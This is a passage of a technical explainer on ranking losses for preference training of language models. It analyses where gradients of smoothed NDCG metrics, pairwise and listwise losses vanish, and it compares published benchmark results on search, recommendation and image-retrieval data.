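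All scores are zero when training starts, so every comparison is at the steepest point of its curve and all soft ranks are equal. The first push on each response is proportional to its gain minus the average gain of the list. In the example, the average gain is 2.75, so the pushes on A, B, C and D are in the ratio 17 : 1 : −7 : −11, which is the right order.

A worse response can still end up scored far above a better one, because all prompts share the same parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained their larger model for one pass over the data, so when it reached a given prompt, updates for other prompts had already changed its scores there. If those updates left a worse response ahead by a log-ratio of 4, the slope for that comparison would be about 1/5,500 of the slope for a tied one.

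The relative size of the lists' gradients matters more here than their absolute size. Zhao and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If every list gave a gradient a thousand times smaller, the steps would change little. But if only some lists are saturated, those lists have almost no influence on the direction of the step, even when they are in the wrong order.

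For NeuralNDCG, Zhao and colleagues chose τ = 1 with the same β. The sharpness for two responses is then β/τ, or 0.1 per unit of log-ratio, 25 times lower than for ApproxNDCG. At a log-ratio gap of 10, the slope is 0.020, still 79% of its peak. Comparing the two methods at these settings therefore also compares a blunt smoothed metric with a sharp one. Separating the effect of the method from the effect of sharpness requires running each method at several levels of sharpness.

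### An S-curve with a slower tail

The logistic curve saturates quickly because it approaches 0 and 1 exponentially, but some other S-curves saturate more slowly. *A General Approximation Framework for Direct Optimization of Information Retrieval Measures* (Qin, Liu and Li, 2008), an earlier technical report on the same work, mentions the arc-tangent, the hyperbolic tangent and the error function as alternatives. Qin, Liu and Li say their conclusions extend naturally to all three, but the exponential error bound does not carry over to the arc-tangent. Its distance from the step shrinks only in proportion to 1 / (α · |gap|), and its slope in proportion to 1 / (α · gap²).

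Zhou and colleagues use a curve with the same kind of tail. To compute their smoothed metric, diffNDCG, they sort the responses through a fixed sequence of comparisons between neighbours, replacing each hard swap with a soft one. The curve for each swap is a straight line with slope α when α · |gap| is at most 1/4. Beyond that, its distance from 0 or 1 is 1 / (16α · |gap|), and its slope is 1 / (16α · gap²).

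At α = 25 and a gap of 1 in either direction, the slope is 0.0025, about seven million times that of the logistic curve. At a gap of 0.5 it is 0.01, about a hundred times as large. The advantage disappears closer to the tie, and at a gap of 0.1 the slope is 0.25, compared with 1.75 for the logistic curve. With the DPO score and αβ = 2.5, the slopes at log-ratio gaps of 2, 4 and 10 would be 0.0063, 0.0016 and 0.00025. A pair in the wrong order by a log-ratio gap of 10 would therefore keep a small but usable gradient.

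The trade-off is lower accuracy. If e is again the distance from the step, the slope of this curve is 16αe² in its tail. At α = 25 and a gap of 1, e is 0.0025, compared with about 10⁻¹¹ for the logistic curve. The soft swap therefore keeps blending responses whose scores are clearly different, and the smoothed metric approximates NDCG less closely.

In their main method, Zhou and colleagues apply this curve to their own per-token score instead of the DPO score. A change of 4 in the log probability of a 200-token response moves the per-token average by only 0.02, so the same α implies a different sharpness. Their scores also don't start tied, because the model already assigns some responses a higher probability than others before this stage of training. A further term shifts each score according to the response's labelled rank, so a better response has to lead by a margin before it counts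 as ahead. This moves the steep part of the curve without widening it.

Even with the slower tail, a gap ten times as wide gives a slope 100 times smaller, and pairs in the right order get the same slope as pairs in the wrong order. The discount also still flattens towards the bottom of the list.

The slope can also point the wrong way, as in ApproxNDCG but for a different reason. After the soft swaps, diffNDCG computes the gain from a blend of labels. Because 2^label − 1 curves upwards, the gain of two blended labels is lower than the same blend of their separate gains. For example, two responses with labels 1 and 0 in the wrong order have an NDCG of 0.631, but a soft swap that moves them a tenth of the way towards the right order lowers the smoothed value to 0.618. For two responses, this reversal occurs when the labels differ by more than about 0.66 and the worse response scores clearly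 higher. The slower tail then preserves a gradient that pushes the two scores further apart in the wrong order.

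## Losses that still give a gradient where NDCG is flat

Smoothed metrics lose their gradient on badly misordered pairs because each S-curve levels off at both ends. A loss that keeps rising as a mistake gets worse avoids this. Search engineers have used several such losses. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) points out that most methods that train language models on preferences also minimise some function of the gap between two scores.

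### The pairwise logistic loss

For a pair of responses with gap g, the pairwise logistic loss, which DPO uses, is

loss = −log σ(g) = log(1 + e^(−g)).

Its derivative is −e^(−g) / (1 + e^(−g)). Multiplying top and bottom by e^g gives −1 / (1 + e^g), which is −σ(−g). A gradient step on the scores therefore raises the better response's score and lowers the worse one's, each in proportion to σ(−g).

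| Gap | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10.00 | 0.99995 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The slope of σ(g) alone is σ(g) · σ(−g), which approaches zero when g is large in either direction. Taking the logarithm divides this slope by σ(g), the factor that vanishes when the pair is in the wrong order, so the gradient now fades only when the pair is in the correct order. *PairIT* (2026), a paper on designing molecules, proves that the DPO gradient becomes exponentially small as the better item's lead grows.

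The gradient with respect to the log-ratio is β times as large. When β = 0.1 and a pair is in the wrong order with a log-ratio gap of 10, this gradient is 0.073. For the same pair, ApproxNDCG has a comparison slope of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ at the settings Zhao and colleagues used for their small model.

The loss also gives a gradient when scores are tied. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, notes that RankNet, a method for ranking search results, uses the same loss, which still pushes tied documents apart if their labels differ. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) observes that every pair in DPO starts from a tie, with a gradient of one half.

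In the example list, where B wrongly leads A by 0.8, the six pairs together push A's score by +1.13, B's by −0.46, C's by −0.13 and D's by −0.54. The pushes on a single response can cancel, but the total push can't be zero for every response while any pair is in the wrong order. Suppose the scores of A, B, C and D change at rates of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In every pair, the better response's score then rises relative to the worse one's at a rate of at least 1, so every pair's loss falls, and a wrongly ordered pair's loss falls at a rate of at least one half. The gradient with respect to the scores is therefore not zero, although the gradient with respect to the parameters could still be zero if different prompts pull the shared parameters in opposite directions.

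### LambdaRank

The logistic loss treats a pair at the top of the list like one at the bottom. LambdaRank, the method that Burges and colleagues introduced in 2006, keeps the logistic gradient but weights it by what the pair is worth to the metric:

push = σ(−gap) × |change in NDCG if the two responses swapped places|.

As in RLPO, the changes in NDCG come from the sorted list and serve as fixed weights. When the example labels are in the correct order and A's score is one point above B's, swapping the two would change NDCG by 0.157. Since σ(−1) is 0.269, the gradient pushing their scores apart is about 0.042, even though NDCG is already 1 and flat there.

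When B wrongly scores 0.8 higher than A, the pair A–B contributes 41% of the total gradient under the logistic loss and 58% under LambdaRank. The share from C–D, at the bottom of the list, drops from 19% under the logistic loss to 1% under LambdaRank.

Burges and colleagues chose this formula from ten candidate rules because it worked best on validation data from a web search engine; they did not derive it from NDCG. To test whether a model trained this way maximises NDCG, Burges describes moving its weights slightly in random directions and checking that average NDCG falls each time. If 459 random directions all lower it, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would raise it. Burges reports that such experiments support the claim that LambdaRank optimises NDCG directly, when NDCG is viewed at a scale too coarse to show its individual steps.

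The weights depend on the current order, which is arbitrary when scores are tied. At the start of DPO-style training, all four scores are zero and the software's tie-breaking rule sets the ranks. The weight of the pair A and B is 0.157 if the rule places A first and B second, but 0.030 if it places them fourth and third. The gradient still pushes each pair in the right direction, but the relative sizes of the pushes depend on the order in which the responses were stored. Shuffling the responses, or averaging the weights over several random orders, would remove this bias.

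*LambdaRank Gradients are Incoherent* (Marcuzzi, Lucchese and Orlando, 2023) shows that even when each push is correct, the total may be smaller for a highly relevant document than for a less relevant one. Suppose three documents with almost tied scores have labels 0, 1 and 0.9, in ranked order. The best document receives a push of 0.125 and the second best 0.134, because swapping with the top document raises NDCG more from third place than from second. A large enough step would put both above the bad document but leave them closer together, or in the wrong order. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that reducing such cases gave statistically significant gains in NDCG.

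LambdaRank is still widely used. It underlies the default ranking objective in XGBoost, a software library for decision trees. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) uses it to train a small separate model that ranks a language model's sampled answers, while Lee and colleagues use it to train the language model itself. They cite LambdaLoss as their source, but their formula uses LambdaRank's weights.

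### LambdaLoss

LambdaRank specifies gradients without defining the function they come from. Such a function exists only if the gradient for one response's score varies with a second response's score exactly as the gradient for the second varies with the first's score. LambdaRank meets this condition as long as the order stays the same, because the weights are then constant and the gradients are those of a weighted logistic loss. The weights change when two responses swap places.

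Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization*, account for the changing weights by treating the order as a hidden variable. In their account, LambdaRank alternates between two steps:

1. Sort the list by the current scores and compute the weight of each pair.
2. Hold the weights fixed and reduce the sum of weight × logistic loss.

This is a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting models with unobserved quantities.

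Bruch (2019), in *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, objects that the resulting loss is not differentiable. In the example list, this happens where A's score rises through 2.0 and A overtakes B. NDCG jumps from 0.843 to 1, but the weighted loss also jumps, from 0.170 to 0.208, because A's leads over C and D carry more weight once A is at the top. The gradient on either side of the jump is still useful, but the value of the loss is a poor measure of progress.

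Wang and colleagues also use the framework to show how loosely LambdaRank follows NDCG. They define an order's penalty as the sum of gain × (1 − discount), divided by the ideal DCG. The penalty equals a constant minus NDCG. They prove that LambdaRank's loss bounds a quantity larger than the penalty. For the example list in fully reversed order, the penalty is 0.623 and the larger quantity is 0.866. Their tighter alternative, NDCG-Loss2, replaces the difference between two discounts with a weight that depends only on how many ranks apart the responses are.

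One drawback of the tighter bound is that its weights shrink as the items in a pair get further apart in rank. In the reversed list, with D first and A last, LambdaRank gives the pair A–D a weight of 0.424, while NDCG-Loss2 gives it 0.052. Yang and colleagues found that 99% of the weights in a truncated version of this loss were below 0.005 on recommendation data, where lists contain thousands of items. In a list of eight, the distance factor only falls from 0.369 for neighbours to 0.018 for the two ends, so the problem is milder, but it still affects the misordered pairs that are furthest apart.

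Wang and colleagues also found that NDCG-Loss2 overfitted easily. On WEB30K, a public search dataset, with the settings tuned for the tree-based version of LambdaRank, it reached an NDCG@5 of 0.987 on the training data, against 0.642 for LambdaRank. With its own tuned settings, it scored slightly lower than LambdaRank on the test data, 0.501 against 0.507, so a closer link to the metric did not by itself give a better model. A mixture of the two losses did best, at 0.512.

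### The hinge loss and the list likelihood

The hinge loss is max(0, m − gap), where m is a chosen margin. Its gradient has size 1 when the gap is below m and zero when the gap is above it. With m = 1, three pairs in the example list have gaps below the margin: A–B, with a gap of −0.8, and A–C and C–D, which are in the right order but by less than 1. The other three pairs contribute nothing, so the total pushes are +2 on A, −1 on B, 0 on C and −1 on D. The hinge loss is therefore flat only where every pair is in the right order by at least the margin.

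A margin can also go inside the logistic loss. *APLOT* (2025), a method for training reward models, subtracts a margin μ from the gap, so the size of the gradient becomes σ(μ − gap). A pair whose gap is exactly μ then gets the same gradient as a tied pair would without the margin, and the gradient shrinks gradually as the gap grows beyond μ.

ListMLE computes one loss for the whole order. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly choosing one of the remaining responses, each with a probability proportional to e^score. The loss is the negative log of the probability of the labelled order. For the example scores, the model chooses A first with probability 0.262, then B from the remaining three with probability 0.791, then C over D with probability 0.690. The product is 0.143 and the loss is 1.94.

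At each stage, the gradient on a response's score is its probability of being chosen, minus 1 if it is the right choice. Gradient descent pushes the score in the opposite direction, so A's push is 1 − 0.262 = 0.738. B's is −0.583 from the first stage and +0.209 from the second, or −0.374 in total. C and D get +0.059 and −0.423. If a better response scores below a worse one, its probability is below one half at the stage where it is the right choice, so that stage pushes it up by more than one half. With two responses, ListMLE is identical to the pairwise logistic loss.

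ListMLE uses only the order of the labels, not their values. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies the Plackett–Luce model to language models and modifies it to allow for errors in the observed ranking, including those caused by near-ties.

### Loss of a different kind from the metric

These losses keep a gradient because they differ from NDCG, so minimising them can favour a list with a lower NDCG. Swapping only A and B puts one pair in the wrong order and gives an NDCG of 0.843. The order A, D, C, B has three wrong pairs but a higher NDCG of 0.936. The summed logistic loss can be barely above 0.693 for the first order but is always above 2.08 for the second. Burges gives a similar case in which moving the top relevant result down three places and another up five reduces the number of wrong pairs from 13 to 11 but lowers NDCG from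 0.77 to 0.44.

Pairwise losses also push on pairs that are already correctly ordered. In the example list, these pairs account for 59% of the total push from the logistic loss. Twenty pairs correctly ordered by a score gap of 3 together push as hard as one pair misordered by the same gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the DPO loss can keep widening gaps when the labels are nearly separable. LambdaRank reduces the push from low-value pairs, but 42% of its push in the example still comes from correctly ordered pairs.

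Among wrong pairs, the largest gradients can go to those that matter least. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) compares a pair whose rewards differ greatly with one whose rewards are almost equal. If the model gives the right preference a probability of 50% in the first pair and 8% in the second, the gradients are 0.50 and 0.92. To correct this, the paper weights each pair by a function of the difference in reward, as LambdaRank does with the difference in NDCG.

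Some of the effort on correctly ordered pairs may be useful, since a tiny lead can be lost on new prompts. Most of the ten rules that Burges and colleagues tried included a margin for such pairs. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) tested a loss whose gradient is zero once a pair's logistic loss falls below a threshold, and it did worse than DPO. The paper attributes this to the missing gradients from easy pairs. But hinge-based variants also did better than this loss, so a flat region on the correct side isn't always harmful.

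The main theoretical defence of these losses is that they are upper bounds on ranking error. The logistic loss divided by log 2 is at least 1 for every wrong pair and positive for every right one, so its sum is at least the number of wrong pairs. If the undivided losses sum to less than log 2, about 0.693, every pair is in the right order, however long the list is. In *Ranking Measures and Loss Functions in Learning to Rank*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2009) prove more generally that the hinge, logistic and ListMLE losses are upper bounds on ranking errors measured by NDCG and similar metrics. Their proof treats ranking as a sequence of classification tasks.

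A bound helps most when the loss can get close to zero. In the example list, the logistic bound is 3.3 wrong pairs, but only one pair is wrong. A single pair whose scores are wrong by 10 counts as more than 14 wrong pairs. Bruch calls ListMLE disconnected from ranking metrics and points out that being an upper bound is necessary but not sufficient, since a constant function equal to 2 also bounds the NDCG loss and its gradient is zero everywhere.

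Bruch therefore also asks for consistency, meaning that the best solution for the loss is also the best for the metric. The softmax loss, which resembles the first stage of ListMLE, is consistent under certain conditions. Pu, Lian and colleagues (*NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence*, 2025) cite proofs that the softmax loss bounds the logarithm of NDCG and is consistent with DCG, but Bruch notes that consistency with NDCG does not hold in general. For DPO, Wills, Li and Ying (*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, 2026) connect the logistic loss to accuracy on pairs. This is a weaker guarantee than one for NDCG, as the order A, D, C, B shows.

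### SL@K, a bound on the truncated metric

Yang and colleagues designed SoftmaxLoss@K, or SL@K, to bound NDCG@K in recommendation, where each item is simply good or not. The derivation starts from −log DCG@K:

1. Replace the discount with 1 / rank, which is never larger.
2. Use Jensen's inequality to obtain a bound in terms of log(rank), summed over the good items in the top K.
3. Write each rank as a count of the items that score at least as high, and replace each 1 in the count with e^(difference in score / τ), which is at least 1 for those items.
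4. Replace the condition "in the top K" with a weight, σ((score − threshold) / τ_w), where the threshold is the K-th highest score.

The loss for a good item is this weight times log Σ e^((other score − its score) / τ), where the sum runs over all items, including the good item itself. An S-curve in step 3 would approximate the count more closely, but it lies below the step function when the other item is ahead, so the result would no longer be a bound. The bound holds if at least two good items are in the top K. With only one, the loss bounds half of −log DCG@K.

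With one good and one bad item, the logarithmic factor is the pairwise logistic loss, so it keeps its gradient when the order is wrong. But the weight shrinks as the good item's score falls below the threshold, so the weight's contribution to a gradient step pushes that score lower. With K = 1 and both temperatures equal to 1, these effects on the gap balance when the bad item scores about 1.85 above the good one. Beyond that, a gradient step that holds the threshold fixed widens the gap.

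In the recommendation models that Yang and colleagues study, scores differ by at most 2, so setting τ_w to 1 or more keeps the weight above 0.1. They present the smaller weights as an advantage because accidental clicks tend to have low scores. SL@K improved results by an average of 6.03% over the best competing loss across four datasets and three types of model. Differences between DPO scores have no upper limit, so training a language model with SL@K would require a larger τ_w or another way to keep the weight from vanishing.

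### The gradients compared

The table gives the slope for two responses, labelled 1 and 0, when their scores move equally in opposite directions. Positive values improve the order and negative values worsen it. All methods use the same scores and natural logarithms. The hinge margin is 1, and SL@K uses K = 1 with both temperatures set to 1.

| Objective | Wrong by 3 | Tie | Right by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
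| NDCG | 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| ApproxNDCG, α = 1 | 0.009 | 0.083 | 0.030 |
| ApproxNDCG, α = 25 | 1 × 10⁻³² | 2.1 | 5 × 10⁻³² |
| SoftRank, w = 1 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| NeuralNDCG, τ = 1 | 0.017 | 0.092 | 0.017 |
| diffNDCG, α = 25 | −0.00005 | 9.0 | 0.0003 |
| Pairwise logistic | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.047 |
| LambdaRank and NDCG-Loss2 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ListMLE | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.047 |
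| SL@K | −0.024 | 0.16 | 0.018 |

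## Measurements on search, recommendation and image-retrieval models

Calculus shows where the gradient of a ranking objective vanishes, but not how often a model reaches those regions during training. Two kinds of experiment provide evidence about this. In a surface probe, researchers change the weights of a trained model or the scores in a constructed list, and record what happens to the metric or its gradient. This can show directly that a region is flat, but only at the points they try. In a benchmark comparison, they train the same model with several losses and compare the test scores. This shows which loss works better in practice, but a low score can have many causes besides a vanishing gradient. Most of these experiments date from 2007 to 2022 and used models far smaller than today's language models.

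### Estimating a gradient from random perturbations

Yue and Burges tried to train on NDCG itself using only its values, in the hope that an average over thousands of queries would be smooth enough. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Choose +1 or −1 at random for every weight in the model.
2. Compute average NDCG after adding c times this pattern to the weights, and again after subtracting it.
3. Divide the difference between the two values by 2c, then by each weight's own +1 or −1, to get an estimated slope for that weight.
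4. Move the weights a little in the direction of the estimated slopes.

Each estimate takes two evaluations of NDCG, regardless of the number of weights. Changing the weights one at a time would take 734 evaluations for a linear model with 367 weights. The guarantee that the errors average out assumes that the function has three derivatives, but NDCG doesn't. The method can therefore work only if c is large compared with the spacing of the jumps.

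Yue and Burges first tested the method on the smooth pairwise logistic loss, where it needed far fewer evaluations than changing one weight at a time. They then used it to train a linear model for NDCG@10 on 10,000 queries from a commercial search engine, with about 26 documents per query.

| Training method | NDCG@10, training data | NDCG@10, test data |
|---|---|---|
| LambdaRank | 0.721 | 0.707 |
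| RankNet (pairwise logistic loss) | 0.715 | 0.699 |
| Random perturbations of NDCG | 0.690 | 0.677 |

The model trained on the metric itself did worst on that metric, even on the training data. Performance dropped by about the same amount from training to test data for all three methods, so overfitting can't explain this. The optimisation failed to find weights as good as those the other methods found. Flatness is one possible reason, but noise is another, since each random pattern mixes the effects of 367 weights. Yue and Burges averaged only two patterns per step and tried few step sizes, because every evaluation required rescoring and re-sorting all the lists. They expected that larger datasets would eventually make the jumps small enough for the method to work.

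They also mention an earlier experiment that bears more directly on flatness. It used the change in NDCG from a small shift in each document's score as the gradient, which worked less well than LambdaRank's formula. A small shift can swap only documents whose scores are already close, whereas LambdaRank also gives a gradient to wrongly ordered documents whose scores are far apart.

### Whether LambdaRank ends at a peak of NDCG

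The flat regions of NDCG would matter less if training with another loss produced weights that optimising NDCG directly could not improve. Yue and Burges looked for signs of this by varying the weights of networks they had trained with LambdaRank. They varied the five largest weights in a single-layer network and all ten weights leading to the output in a two-layer network. As each weight moved away from its trained value, average NDCG behaved as it would near a local peak.

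Varying one weight at a time can miss an improvement that requires two weights to change together. Burges describes a test with 459 random directions that covers such combinations, but it can also miss improvements. The steps must be long enough to cross many jumps, and over a long step the surface's curvature can outweigh a slight upward slope. In a network with many weights, a random direction is also nearly at right angles to the steepest one. All 459 steps could therefore lower NDCG even though a small improvement was available.

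The probes suggest that a loss with a usable gradient can bring a model close to a local peak of NDCG. Yue and Burges concluded that it would be hard to improve on LambdaRank with the same kind of network, though their result does not rule out a higher peak elsewhere.

### An irrelevant image with almost no gradient

Ramzi, Thome and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Decomposable Average Precision for Image Retrieval*, constructed a small case in which SmoothAP, a smoothed version of average precision, fails on a wrongly ordered list. For each relevant image, average precision takes the share of relevant images among those ranked at or above it, then averages these shares. SmoothAP replaces the ranks with sums of logistic curves, as ApproxNDCG does.

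In this case, an irrelevant image ranks first of three, scoring 0.13 above one relevant image and 0.14 above the other. These gaps are modest for cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, but Ramzi and colleagues train with a temperature of 0.01, so even the smaller gap is 13 times the temperature.

At this temperature, the comparison between the irrelevant image and the nearer relevant one has a slope of 0.00023, against 25 at a tie. The comparison between the two relevant images, which are only 0.01 apart, has a slope of 19.7. The formula for average precision then gives the irrelevant image a downward push of 0.00004, the lower relevant image an upward push of 0.59, and the higher one an equal downward push. Nearly all of the gradient therefore goes towards swapping the two relevant images, which can't change average precision.

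The repaired loss, SupAP, differs from SmoothAP in two ways. Comparisons between relevant images use the exact step function and so contribute no gradient. When an irrelevant image outscores a relevant one by more than about 0.05, a straight line with a slope of 100 replaces the logistic curve. In the three-image case, the size of the gradient on the irrelevant image's score rises from 0.00004 to about 1.0.

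Ramzi and colleagues then trained an image network, ResNet-50, with both losses. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the top-ranked image is relevant. The last column shows the results with an added calibration term, which pushes the scores of relevant images above 0.9 and those of irrelevant images below 0.6.

| Dataset | SmoothAP | SupAP | SupAP with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
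| CUB (11,788 photographs of birds) | 62.1 | 62.9 | 64.2 |
| Stanford Online Products (120,053 images) | 80.9 | 81.4 | 82.0 |
| iNaturalist (461,939 photographs of wildlife) | 59.7 | 61.2 | 64.5 |

SupAP also beat SmoothAP by 0.4 to 1.8 points on all three datasets when batches held 32, 128 or 224 images instead of 64. Batch size had a much larger effect than replacing SmoothAP with SupAP. On iNaturalist, going from 32 to 224 images per batch raised SmoothAP's score from 53.3 to 66.6. In a separate comparison with five runs per method, standard deviations were as high as 0.48 points on CUB and about 0.1 on iNaturalist. SupAP's gain on iNaturalist is therefore much larger than the variation between runs, but its gain on CUB is not much larger.

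Ramzi and colleagues introduced the calibration term to make scores comparable between batches. It also applies a constant gradient to the score of any irrelevant image above 0.6, so it may partly compensate for a vanished gradient. Its contribution therefore can't be attributed to either effect alone.

SupAP combines two repairs, so its better results than SmoothAP don't show which of them helped. In another experiment on iNaturalist, Ramzi and colleagues varied only the slope of the straight line and report that a positive slope gave better results than a slope of zero. Since a slope of zero leaves badly ordered images with no gradient, this is fairly direct evidence that restoring the gradient helps. Results were stable for slopes between 10 and 100 and fell when the slope was much larger, probably because badly ordered images then dominated the gradient.

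### NeuralNDCG and ApproxNDCG on search data

Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski trained a small Transformer, which reads all the documents for a query together, with NeuralNDCG and several other losses. On the search dataset WEB30K, NeuralNDCG and LambdaRank both reached an NDCG@5 of about 0.516, while ApproxNDCG reached 0.491. On Istella, another public search dataset, NeuralNDCG reached 0.657, LambdaRank 0.659 and ApproxNDCG 0.631. ApproxNDCG's deficit of about 2.5 points seems to fit Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski's suggestion that its S-curve makes the gradient vanish.

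However, the networks differed slightly, because Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski added a tanh output function for NeuralNDCG alone, which performed worse without it. Tanh keeps scores between −1 and 1, so no two scores could differ by more than 2. ApproxNDCG had no such limit, so its scores could spread until its comparisons saturated. With α = 1, the same limit would have kept every comparison in ApproxNDCG above 42% of its peak slope. The output function may therefore explain part of the difference in results.

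They also searched for the best steepness, α, between 0.01 and 100, and no value beat 1 for ApproxNDCG. A lower α might be expected to help if saturation were the main problem, but a network with unlimited scores can cancel out a low α by spreading its scores further apart, so the result is inconclusive. They chose these settings on the test data and did not report the variation between runs.

The results for other losses in the same comparison make it harder to attribute ApproxNDCG's performance to the S-curve. ListMLE keeps a strong gradient on wrongly ordered items, yet it scored only 0.599 on Istella, more than three points below ApproxNDCG. A simple regression on the labels scored 0.656.

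The truncation experiments are a better test because the missing gradients are known. LambdaRank for NDCG@5 gives no weight to pairs of documents that both rank below the top five. The table shows test NDCG@5 on WEB30K for losses truncated at different ranks.

| Loss | Top 5 | Top 10 | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralNDCG | 0.503 | 0.509 | 0.516 |
| LambdaRank | 0.487 | 0.497 | 0.516 |
| RankNet | 0.491 | 0.510 | 0.498 |

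NeuralNDCG and LambdaRank reached a higher NDCG@5 when trained on the whole list than when trained on NDCG@5 itself. Documents outside the top five evidently carried useful information that the truncated losses mostly left out. RankNet instead did best when truncated at ten.

### A reversal with a different training procedure

Qiu, Hu and colleagues compared many of the same losses in *Large-Scale Stochastic Optimization of NDCG Surrogates for Deep Learning with Provable Convergence* (2022), using the same type of Transformer and the same split of WEB30K as Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski. This time, ApproxNDCG scored slightly higher than NeuralNDCG, with an NDCG@3 of 0.5114 against 0.5101. The standard deviation over three runs was 0.0005 for each.

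Qiu and colleagues used a different training procedure. They sampled only some of the documents for each query, and they pretrained every model with a different loss before applying the one under test. The 2.5-point deficit disappeared under this procedure, so it can't be a fixed property of the loss.

Their results on film recommendation vary just as much. Each test list contains one relevant film among roughly 20,000, so the scores are low.

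| Loss | MovieLens20M, NDCG@20 | Netflix Prize, NDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|
| RankNet | 0.0744 ± 0.0013 | 0.0489 ± 0.0003 |
| LambdaRank | 0.0913 ± 0.0002 | 0.0693 ± 0.0002 |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.0938 ± 0.0003 | 0.0592 ± 0.0009 |
| NeuralNDCG | 0.0901 ± 0.0003 | 0.0718 ± 0.0003 |
| SONG | 0.0969 ± 0.0002 | 0.0749 ± 0.0002 |

ApproxNDCG scores higher than NeuralNDCG on one dataset and clearly lower on the other, and both differences are much larger than the spread between runs. Although RankNet's gradient never vanishes on a wrongly ordered pair, RankNet has the lowest score on both datasets, probably because it gives a pair near the bottom of 20,000 films as much weight as a pair at the top.

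Qiu and colleagues propose SONG, which counts the items ahead of a relevant one with a squared hinge, max(0, difference + margin)². The hinge keeps rising as a mistake gets worse, but the discount flattens as the count grows, so the slope fades slowly. With one relevant item, one irrelevant item and a margin of 1, the slope is 0.38 at a tie, 0.037 when the order is wrong by 3 and 0.005 when it is wrong by 10. The slope for ApproxNDCG with α = 1 is 0.000009 when the order is wrong by 10.

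SONG improved on the best competing loss by 3.3% on MovieLens20M and 4.3% on Netflix Prize. The slower fading of its gradient may have contributed, but SONG also keeps a running average of each item's estimated rank, which reduces the error from sampling the list. It therefore differs from ApproxNDCG in both the curve and the method of estimation.

### Repairing the gradient one step at a time

A more controlled approach is to keep the metric and alter only the gradient. Yu (2020), in *Optimize What You Evaluate With*, did this by computing the metric from exact ranks while taking the gradient from a separate logistic curve with a steepness of 1. Yu built three versions of this method:

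- The plain version uses the ordinary slope of the logistic curve, which fades on both sides of a tie.
- The label-signed version reverses or removes the contribution of a comparison where the labels require it, so that documents with equal labels no longer push on each other.
- The repaired version also removes the factor that makes the slope fade when a pair is in the wrong order. For a pair that is wrong by 3, the slope rises from 0.045 to 1.9.

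Yu applied each version to NDCG, average precision, precision (the share of top-ranked documents that are relevant) and expected reciprocal rank, which models a user who stops at the first satisfactory result. The table shows test NDCG@5 on WEB30K, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Metric used in training | Plain | Label-signed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.4565 | 0.4568 | 0.4604 |
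| Average precision | 0.4337 | 0.4606 | 0.4646 |
| Precision | 0.4363 | 0.4587 | 0.4628 |
| Expected reciprocal rank | 0.4418 | 0.4451 | 0.4551 |

Correcting the vanishing gradients raised the score for every metric, by between 0.004 and 0.010. Correcting the gradients' signs helped precision and average precision much more, adding 0.022 and 0.027 respectively. For these two metrics, gradients in the wrong direction seem to have lowered the scores more than gradients that were too small. The three-image case also has gradients in the wrong direction, because the relevant images push against each other.

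Part of the repaired version's gain may come from its network design rather than the repair. Yu tried four designs, with different activation functions, and reported one for each method. For all four metrics, the reported design differs between the label-signed and repaired versions.

Yu also trained ordinary ApproxNDCG with α = 10 and obtained 0.4554, 0.0011 below the plain version for NDCG. At a score gap of 1, the slope with α = 1 is more than 400 times the slope with α = 10. This had almost no effect on the result, perhaps because each network could adjust the spread of its scores to suit the curve.

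Yu found that a rectified linear unit (ReLU) in the last layer usually lowered performance. ReLU turns every negative value into zero, and Yu attributes the drop to the resulting ties between documents. But ReLU's slope is also zero for negative inputs, so those documents receive no gradient, whatever the loss or ranking metric.

Three of the studies trained neural networks on WEB30K with some of the same losses.

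| Loss | Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski, NDCG@5 | Yu, NDCG@5 | Qiu and colleagues, NDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ApproxNDCG | 0.4907 | 0.4554 | 0.5114 |
| NeuralNDCG | 0.5156 | – | 0.5101 |
| LambdaRank | 0.5155 | – | 0.5118 |
| RankNet | 0.4984 | – | 0.5105 |
| ListNet | 0.5075 | 0.4534 | 0.5058 |
| ListMLE | 0.4981 | 0.4507 | 0.5074 |

Scores can be compared only within a column, because the networks and cut-offs differ between columns. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski also count a list with no relevant documents as perfect, which raises all their scores. ListNet uses a softmax to turn both labels and scores into probabilities, and penalises the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

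ApproxNDCG ranks last in the first column, first in the second and second in the third. Yu writes that the method's strong result agrees with earlier experiments on deep networks by Bruch, Zoghi and colleagues. All three studies use the same S-curve for ApproxNDCG, though with different steepness, so the curve alone can't explain why its rankings differ so much.

### Warm starts and annealing

Qiu and colleagues pretrained their models because they feared that optimising NDCG from a bad starting point would lead to a poor local optimum. They first trained each model with a softmax loss similar to ListNet, then reset the last layer to random values and continued training with the loss under test. The reset randomises the scores, but the earlier layers already extract useful features from the documents.

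This pretraining allows a fair test of how well each loss completes training, but it reveals less about whether a loss can train a model from scratch. Neither Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski nor Yu describes such pretraining, and their ApproxNDCG models still ended within a few points of the other neural networks. Even if ApproxNDCG lost some gradient, enough remained for its models to learn most of what the other models did.

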